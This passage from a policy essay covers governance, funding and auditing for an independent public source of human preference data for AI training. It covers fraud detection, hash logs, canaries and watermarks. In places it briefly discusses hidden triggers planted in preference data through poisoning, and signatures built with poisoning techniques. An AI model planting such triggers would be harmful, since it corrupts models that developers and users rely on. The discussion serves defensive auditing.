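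The data source could ask people from opposed political camps to review the questions before annotators see them. Each camp could also write the answer that represents its view, so that its opponents don't write it for them. Reviewers should not have a veto, because each camp would use it to remove the subjects on which it expected to lose. When reviewers can't agree on wording, the source can test both versions on random halves of the sample and publish both results.

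Panels of opposed parties have a mixed record in American government. The Federal Election Commission can have no more than three members from one party and needs four votes to act, so it often deadlocks, and in spring 2025 it lost so many members that it could no longer make most decisions. Piper's *Dismantling Independence* describes how Trump has fired members of supposedly protected boards and ended the representation of both parties on some of them. A source could avoid relying on party leaders by drawing its reviewers at random from annotators who say they support each side. It would also need some reviewers who support neither, since many people don't fit into two camps. No large preference dataset has used this method, so nobody knows how much it would change the votes.

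### Federal rules on neutral AI

The US government has its own definition of neutrality for the AI it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Truthfulness includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. Neutrality means that developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump justified the order by saying that some developers had sacrificed accuracy to ideology, and the order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both requirements into their contracts.

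The rules apply to what the government buys, so a developer can still sell a different model to everyone else. They allow developers to show compliance by disclosing their instructions and tests, without handing over the model. A public source could make compliance easier to show, because a developer could point to published prompts, instructions and votes instead of asking officials to trust its contractors.

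The rules could also put pressure on the source. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and gives no example from the political right. If 60% of a representative sample preferred an answer that officials considered too favourable to diversity programmes, a developer with federal contracts might avoid the data or ask the source to drop the prompt. The same officials would judge whether a chatbot is truthful about the 2020 election, and they work for a president who still disputes its result.

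A source can't make its data acceptable to every government, and if it tried, each government would gain a say in the results. But it can keep experts' findings of fact, such as who won an election, separate from the public's votes on what a chatbot should say. Critics could then attack one without discrediting the other.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

A company can lose its neutrality much faster than a government can take it away from a statistical agency. Scale AI, which supplied annotators for InstructGPT and HelpSteer3, used to work for many competing developers. In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta's shares carried no voting rights, and Scale said it would remain independent and protect its customers' data.

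Some customers left anyway. Reuters reported within days, citing unnamed sources, that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to pay it about 200 million dollars that year for human-labelled data and now intended to move most of the work elsewhere. OpenAI also stopped working with Scale, though it said it had begun to withdraw before the deal. A month later Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff. Its new chief executive blamed overexpansion, so the loss of customers may not be the only cause.

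Nobody had shown that Meta saw a competitor's data, but the possibility was enough to worry developers, because the prompts and instructions they send to a vendor reveal what they are working on. A public source would have fewer secrets to leak, since it publishes nearly everything. It would still hold some if it tested unreleased models, and developers would have the same reason to suspect that a rival's money was influencing the choice of prompts.

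A source should rule out the conflict from the start instead of promising to manage it. No developer should own a share of the source, appoint a board member or provide more than a small part of its income. Wang's move also suggests that senior staff should have to wait a year or more before working for a developer. This rule would make hiring harder, because developers pay far more than a public institution could.

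### Who should pay and who should govern

To compare the alternatives, suppose a source costs 20 million dollars a year.

| Model | Who could apply pressure | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Ministers, through appointments and budgets | Confidentiality law and official address lists | A new government can change the rules |
| Endowment | Founding donors, through their choice of trustees | No annual request for money | Needs a very large sum at the start |
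| Levy on developers | Industry lobbyists and the legislature | No developer can withhold its share | Income depends on the industry it studies |
| Several countries together | Large contributors that threaten to leave | No single government is in control | Slow decisions, especially on disputed subjects |

A government could easily afford a feedback source at $20 million, which is about 3% of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' budget. More people would probably take part in an official survey than in one run by an unknown charity. But the American cases count against a government-run source more than against any other model, and it would be easier to abolish than a statistical agency because pensions and interest rates wouldn't depend on it. People might also doubt a government's motives for asking them what chatbots should say about it.

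An endowment that spends 4% of its value each year would need 500 million dollars. That is less than 4% of what Meta paid for its stake in Scale, but few donors outside the technology industry could provide it. Donors would have no leverage over the source after giving the money, unless they chose the trustees or reserved a right to take it back. Governments would still have some leverage, because charities depend on tax exemptions. In 2025 Trump threatened to remove the exemption of Harvard, which has the largest university endowment in the world. An endowed body can also grow complacent, because nobody can cut its funding when it stops being useful.

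A levy has a good precedent in accounting. The body that sets American accounting standards used to rely partly on donations from the firms and companies that had to follow them. The risk of this became clear after its international counterpart asked the energy company Enron for money in 2001. An email from Enron's auditor, published the following year, showed that Enron wanted to know whether a donation would buy influence. After Enron collapsed, Congress replaced the donations to the American body with a compulsory fee on listed companies, which buys no company influence because all of them have to pay it.

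A 1.6% levy on the sales of the annotation company Mercor alone could raise 20 million dollars a year, at the rate of its sales in early 2026. But a levy on human annotation would push developers further towards AI feedback. A fee based on developers' total revenue would avoid this, and it would also spare small research groups if the legislature set a minimum size. As with the public data trust's royalties, income would still depend on the industry's sales, and the legislature could change the rate to punish an unwelcome result.

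Shared control by several countries makes that kind of punishment harder, though large members keep considerable power. The United States paid 22% of the budget of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, until 2011, when it stopped paying because the agency had admitted Palestine as a member. A feedback source could cap each country's contribution at a tenth of the budget and keep complete copies of its data in several member countries, so that no single country could shut it down or delete its records. Member governments would still disagree about which subjects to cover, and some would object to any prompt about their own leaders. They should therefore have no vote on prompts, and decisions about them would remain with the chief methodologist.

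Combining the funding models makes the source less dependent on any one of them. If four unrelated funders each pay a quarter of the source's costs and it keeps a year's spending in reserve, it can lose one funder and continue at full size for four years. That is the length of an American presidential term, and long enough to find a replacement without changing prompts to please anyone.

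## Audit methods and what each can detect

An independent source can still publish false data if its contractors deceive it. The American survey company Op4G and its offshoot Slice billed clients more than 10 million dollars between 2014 and early 2025 for work containing fabricated answers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Man Pleads Guilty*. In later years, false data brought in about 90% of their revenue. Staff paid people they called "ants" a small fee to pose as genuine respondents, and told them how to answer the screening questions, how long to spend on each survey and how to hide their location.

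Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) reports that Op4G often mixed real and fake answers, so clients couldn't tell how much of their data was false. A new chief operating officer exposed the scheme. One team at Northwestern University threw away its data and collected everything again, which was the only way it could learn that its main findings held.

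An audit is a check by outsiders that the data were collected and released as described. A feedback source would need several kinds of audit because each covers only part of the process from recruitment to release.

### Publishing the methods

*Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), lists twelve things that survey organisations should disclose with their results. These include who paid for the survey, the exact questions and instructions, how the organisation recruited and paid people, how many answered, how it weighted them, and whom it excluded. Organisations must also disclose any use of AI and state explicitly if some "respondents" were not human. AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* add that outsiders should be able to get the data, with identifying details removed, on request no more than a year after the findings appear.

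A feedback source should also publish which models wrote the responses, with what settings, and how it paired and ordered them. In 2018, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed similar documentation for training data, called "datasheets", which record why someone made a dataset, what it contains, what its makers removed and who maintains it.

Disclosure lets an auditor notice missing information, such as the number of people who refused to take part, but it can't expose a contractor who lies. AAPOR checks members of its transparency scheme by reviewing two public reports from each every two years, according to its *Transparency Initiative Update*. The reviewers look for the required items without testing whether they are true.

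### Re-contacting annotators

To find invented annotators, an auditor can pick some at random, contact them and ask whether they took part, when, and what they were paid. Suppose a share *f* of the records is fabricated and the auditor recognises a fabrication with probability *d*. The chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - fd)^n$$

If 1% of the records are fabricated and the auditor recognises every fabrication, checking 300 records gives about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. Auditors rarely recognise every fabrication, though. AAPOR's *Data Falsification Task Force Report* (2022) cites a 1969 study in which 14 of 100 people who had not been interviewed said they had. At that rate, an auditor would recognise about 86% of fabrications.

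| Fabrications recognised | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 86% | 93% | 347 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

The bottom row is closest to the Op4G fraud. The ants were real people who had filled in the surveys, so they could have confirmed that to an auditor. An auditor who gets phone numbers from the contractor may be calling the contractor's accomplices. It's much safer to use the source's own record of whom it invited, especially if it recruited them by post.

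Finding no fabricated records in 300 perfect re-contact checks shows only that they are probably less than 1% of the total. A source with a million comparisons could still contain almost 10,000 fabricated ones, several times the 2,000 or so that might plant a hidden trigger. Re-contact also can't catch a real annotator who voted dishonestly.

Genuine annotators can forget that they took part. If a sample of 300 includes three fabrications and 2% of the genuine annotators deny taking part, the auditor gets about six false alarms alongside the three real cases. A denial should therefore lead to a further check, such as checking payment records. A changed vote is even weaker evidence of fraud, since people in one test repeated only 68% of their judgments after three days.

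Survey organisations usually re-contact 5 to 15% of their sample, and they find more fraud when they also target suspicious patterns. In one comparison described by AAPOR, random checks of 1,706 cases exposed one dishonest interviewer, while targeted checks of 1,737 cases exposed ten. In a Baltimore survey, six interviewers recorded response rates of 54 to 85%, compared with 31% for the other interviewers, and nearly half of the six interviewers' 451 interviews turned out to be false. Random checks are still necessary because careful cheats can produce data that looks normal, and only a random sample shows how common fraud is overall.

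Auditors can also search for copied records. In Kuwait, an interviewer for the Arab Barometer survey duplicated his interviews and changed every tenth answer, so 122 of his 123 interviews matched another on at least 80% of answers. A similar test flagged nearly one in five of about 1,000 national surveys, but the study that used it drew strong criticism. Honest answers often match when a survey has few questions, few options or people who think alike. Preference data usually offer only two options, so a feedback source would get many false matches on prompts where most people agree.

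### What audits of the Census Bureau found

The US Census Bureau re-interviews some households to catch staff who invent answers. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *The Census Bureau Needs to Improve Its Performance Management Processes* (2023) examined how well this worked on several major surveys. For the survey behind the unemployment rate, the Bureau selected 24,500 of 818,000 cases in one cycle and completed 15,500 re-interviews, just under 2% of all cases. For its housing survey, the average re-interview took place more than 40 days after the original interview, although the goal was 14 days.

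The Bureau was better at finding discrepancies than at following up on them. Depending on the survey, it never referred 50 to 82% of them for investigation. Most types of discrepancy are minor, but managers did not record why they decided against investigating. The Bureau also failed to redo some interviews by staff who were already confirmed to have falsified data. It accepted all the inspector general's recommendations.

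The Census Bureau (2020) completed almost 1.6 million re-interviews to check the work of its 2020 census takers, and estimated that 0.4% of them might have falsified their work or done it badly enough to need redoing. The Juneau Empire's *Census early analysis shows falsifying data was rare* describes a critical report which found that the Bureau had left 355,000 re-interviews unfinished and had done none for more than a third of the census takers who had interviewed a household. The Bureau replied that it had screened everyone's work for unusual patterns, so the people it didn't re-check had given no cause for concern. The 0.4% therefore includes only what the Bureau's methods could detect, and may leave out people who cheated carefully.

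An audit can also clear people. When someone accused a Census Bureau supervisor of telling staff to falsify survey data, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General investigated and found no evidence of it. The Office still told the Bureau in 2014 to create an independent checking system, and Savage's *Moving from Decentralized to Centralized Reinterview* describes how the Bureau centralised its re-interviews. AAPOR also advises against letting supervisors check their own teams, because they may be involved in falsification. A feedback source should publish how many checks it planned and completed, and an outsider should decide when to close a suspicious case.

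### Planting test records

Gold items test annotators, but an auditor can also test the institution by planting records. For example, 50 volunteers could enrol as ordinary annotators, keep private copies of their votes and look for them in the published file. If the source had dropped or altered the votes of a random 5% of its annotators, there would be a 92% chance that at least one volunteer was affected. The volunteers would almost certainly miss a small, targeted change, such as removing the two votes that decided the top place in the Arena data.

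This works only if volunteers can enrol. A source that invites people by post would have to let the auditor recruit some of those it had already invited. The source could also give every annotator a receipt for checking that their vote is in the file. But a receipt that shows which answer someone chose would help anyone buying votes, so ordinary receipts should confirm only that the record exists.

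An auditor could test the source's fraud controls by hiring people to cheat. If 15 of 20 fake accounts got through, the controls would be catching only about a quarter of such attempts. The auditor would have to give the source a sealed list of the fake accounts beforehand, so it could remove their votes before release.

### Repeating part of the collection

Hiring a second contractor to ask new people the same questions can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. In a 2024 survey paid for by the Bible Society, a Christian charity, YouGov found that 12% of people attended church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018, with a marked rise among the young (YouGov, *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*). The charity called the result a "Quiet Revival".

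According to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report* (2026), the charity delayed publication for three months while its researchers asked about weighting, sampling and question wording. But it had no access to YouGov's fraud-detection systems and had to accept YouGov's word that they had worked. YouGov also re-examined the data when the survey attracted attention, and found nothing wrong.

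The British Social Attitudes survey, which the research institute NatCen runs using randomly selected addresses, found the opposite trend. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that the share of adults attending a Christian service every week fell from 8% in 2018 to 5% in 2024. The random sample had about 3,900 people in 2024, against roughly 13,000 in YouGov's. NatCen published its doubts shortly before Christmas 2025. In March 2026 YouGov announced that a new review had found fraudulent respondents, especially in the groups that its survey had emphasised, and the charity withdrew its report.

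Repeating a collection with a second contractor exposes a problem only if the two contractors don't share it. If both buy respondents from the same online panels, they may both recruit the same fake accounts and get the same wrong answer. The second contractor should therefore recruit differently, ideally by random sampling.

The auditor also has to allow for chance. With 1,000 people in each sample, two contractors who had done the same job would still differ by more than about 4.4 percentage points on about ten of 200 prompts by chance. The auditor should therefore decide in advance how many gaps that large, or what average gap, would trigger an investigation.

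### Recalculating the results

If the source publishes its unweighted votes, population totals and code, anyone can recalculate the results. This catches mistakes and shows how much a result depends on a disputed choice. In the earlier example, weighting for age reduced answer A's share from a 54% majority to 48%, so critics should be able to try other weights. AAPOR's guidance lets firms describe a proprietary weighting method in general terms, which may be reasonable for a commercial pollster, but a public source has no proprietary method to protect.

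Recalculation also has to include what the source removed. Outsiders can recompute OpenAI's CoVal-full scores from the published criteria, but that doesn't test whether the company was right to remove other criteria.

A correct record count doesn't show that the records are real. Charlie Javice sold a start-up called Frank to JPMorgan Chase for $175 million by claiming that it had 4.25 million users. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Javice had someone create a synthetic dataset of invented users, then gave it to an outside company, which confirmed that it had more than 4.25 million rows.

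### Logs that reveal changes

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code that works like a fingerprint. If a source publishes the code before it publishes the file, which is called a hash commitment, anyone can later check that the file hasn't changed.

In a toy version, the source publishes a code calculated from a list of votes. It counts A as 1 and B as 2, and starts with a code of 0. For each vote, it multiplies the current code by 7, adds the vote's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The votes A, B, A, A give the codes 1, 9, 64 and 61, so the source publishes 61. If an insider later changes the B to an A, the codes become 1, 8, 57 and 12. Anyone who recalculates them gets 12 instead of 61 and knows that someone has altered the list.

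Someone could easily find other votes that also lead to 61, but real hash functions, such as SHA-256, produce codes so long that in practice nobody can find a second file with the same one. Each code depends on all the earlier votes, so the source can add votes to the end but can't quietly change old ones. This kind of record is called an append-only log. To correct a mistake, the source adds a new entry that cancels the old one. Several outside organisations should keep copies of the codes, since otherwise the source could rewrite the votes and the codes together.

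Hashing alone doesn't keep votes private. A vote can only be A, B or one of a few other options, so someone could hash each option and see which one matches. The source can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it. If an annotator asks for their data to be deleted, the source can destroy the record and its random number, and the remaining hash will reveal nothing.

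The source could also publish a hash of its prompt list and selection rule while keeping both secret until it has collected the votes. It could do the same with the questions in an evaluation test and reveal them after use, so that outsiders could confirm it hadn't changed them to suit a developer.

An auditor can't tell from a log whether a vote was honest when it arrived. The ants' answers, for example, would have passed every hash check. An auditor also can't use a log to find votes that the source discarded before recording them. Planted annotators and receipts are meant to detect those.

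### Training a reference reward model

An auditor can also test whether a new release changes the model trained on it. After each release, the auditor would train the same small reward model with the same settings, then compare its choices on a fixed set of response pairs with those of the model trained on the previous release. To measure how much models differ by chance, the auditor can train two on random halves of the old release. If those two differ on 8% of the test pairs, but models trained on equally large samples of the old and new releases differ on 15%, the data have changed.

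The difference could come from public opinion, the mix of annotators, the prompts or the contractor. Retraining without each contractor's votes in turn would help narrow down the cause. If the difference disappears when one contractor's data are left out, its annotators are the ones to re-contact.

This test would probably miss a hidden trigger, because an auditor who doesn't know the secret word has no reason to include it.

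### How much detail to publish

The more an auditor can see, the easier it is to identify annotators. Suppose a source with 3,000 annotators publishes each one's sex, age group (out of six), region (out of 12), education (out of four) and religion (out of six). These allow 3,456 combinations, more than the number of annotators, so many annotators would have a combination that no one else shares. Someone who knew that a colleague had taken part could find that colleague's votes on abortion. Written reasons and personal prompts add further clues.

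| Method | What outsiders can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open files | Every vote and profile | Anyone can try to identify annotators, and the source can't recall the files |
| Secure research access | Every vote and profile, inside a controlled system | Whoever approves researchers can turn critics away |
| Suppression | Votes and profiles that many people share | Small minorities disappear from the data |
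| Differential privacy | Totals with random noise added | Exact recalculation becomes impossible |

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what a publication can reveal about one person. It requires that, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results *S*,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(D') \in S)$$

where *M* is the procedure that produces the published results. A smaller ε means more privacy, because the results look nearly the same whether or not that person took part. The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise.

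For a single vote count with ε set to 1, the standard noise is about 1.4 votes, which hardly matters when 600 of 1,000 people chose A. But if each person votes on 70 prompts, the simplest way to protect all their votes together multiplies the noise by 70. The count of 600 would then typically be wrong by about 99 votes, or ten percentage points. Better methods add less noise, but differential privacy still suits summaries more than the individual votes that developers need for training.

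If only approved researchers can see detailed profiles, an outside committee should approve the researchers, since a source that chose its own auditors could pick friendly ones. Confidentiality complicates audits of official surveys too. Census Bureau staff reviewed the inspector general's 2023 report for confidential information before its release, and the published case counts had been adjusted to protect respondents.

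### Checking what developers did with the data

Coyne warned that a developer might claim public backing after using only the votes it liked. To catch this, someone would have to check the developer's training as well as the source's data. The data trust that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2023 set itself an even harder task, because developers would promise to use only its data. The plan has three steps:

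1. The trust hides "digital signatures" in the data. These are secret inputs that make a model trained on the data give secret answers, using the same techniques as a poisoning attack.
2. The developer hands over snapshots of the model from different points in training, along with a list of the data used between them. The trust repeats some of these stretches and checks that it gets nearly the same result.
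3. The company that rents out the computers compares a hash of the model it is about to run with a hash of the model that the trust checked.

Chan and colleagues didn't know whether anyone could make signatures that were hard to find, reliable and harmless to the model. They acknowledged that repeating all the training would cost as much as the original training, while repeating only selected parts came with no formal guarantee of detecting cheating. A developer with its own computers could run a different model from the one it had shown. The trust could compare the two models' answers to secret questions, but only if it had a copy of the verified model.

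The second step also requires the first snapshot to have random weights, to rule out earlier training on private data. Preference training always starts from an existing model, so a feedback source would have to check all the earlier training too. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) improved the method for checking snapshots and dealt with the attacks known at the time, but it still requires a trusted auditor with access to the training data and the model's weights.

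*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that a suspiciously high score on a test of how familiar a text is to a model doesn't prove the model was trained on it, because nobody knows what the score would have been without that training. Random selection solves this problem. Suppose a source writes 1,000 similar invented sentences, picks one by lottery and plants it in the data as a "canary". If the model wasn't trained on the data, the canary has a one in 1,000 chance of scoring highest.

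Other experiments suggest that such marks can survive a developer's later processing. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes planting passages about things that don't exist and still detecting them after further training, just by asking the model questions. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026), Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang made small edits so that certain pairs of words appeared together more often. They could detect this from the model's output even when the marked data made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning text. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that canaries remained detectable after complete paraphrasing. Its test would score a model trained on the marked text above one not trained on it more than 86% of the time.

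These methods mainly concern text that a model learns to imitate. A reward model learns only which response to score higher, so a canary in preference data might leave a much fainter trace in the finished chatbot. The source would also have to hide canaries in data that it had promised to make fully open, though it could announce how many there are, publish a hash of the list and reveal the list later.

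A canary also shows only that a developer used some of the data. The developer could discard every vote it disliked and still keep the canaries by accident. Planting separate canaries in different subjects might help detect this. If those in medical prompts left a trace and those in political prompts didn't, there would be reason to ask whether the developer had dropped the political data.

A developer could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show how it trained a model without revealing the model or the data, but this is far too slow in practice. *ZKPROV* (2025) concludes that such proofs of training generally can't handle large language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step on a fairly small image model. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

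Liang and colleagues therefore take on the easier problem of proving a finished model's test score. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test, then proves the score without revealing the model's weights. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

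A public source could use this method, with prompts and votes it collected after the developer's commitment, to test whether a model agrees with the public. A good score wouldn't prove that the developer had trained on public data. But a developer that had ignored the votes it disliked would find it harder to claim that its model reflected them.

### Which checks catch which failures

| Failure | Checks most likely to catch it | What could still get through |
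|---|---|---|
| A contractor invents annotators | Re-contact by outsiders, a second contractor | Accomplices who confirm that they took part |
| The sample is skewed | Published recruitment methods, a second contractor using a random sample | A skew that both samples share |
| Fraud controls don't work | Hired cheats, a second contractor | Methods of cheating that the auditor didn't try |
| The weights or totals are wrong | Recalculation from unweighted votes | False records that add up correctly |
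| A funder swaps prompts | A commitment to the prompt list and selection rule | Bias in the original list |
| The source drops votes before logging them | Planted annotators, receipts | A few well-chosen omissions |
| An insider changes votes after logging | An append-only log with outside copies | Changes made before logging |
| A contractor slants its annotators' votes | A reference reward model, a second contractor | A slant too small to distinguish from chance |
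| An attacker plants a hidden trigger | None reliably, though re-contact may expose invented accounts | Real annotators who vote as the attacker asks |
| A developer falsely says it used the data | Canaries | Use of only the votes it liked |
| A developer's model ignores the public's views | A test on new votes after the developer commits to the model | A different model running in the actual product |
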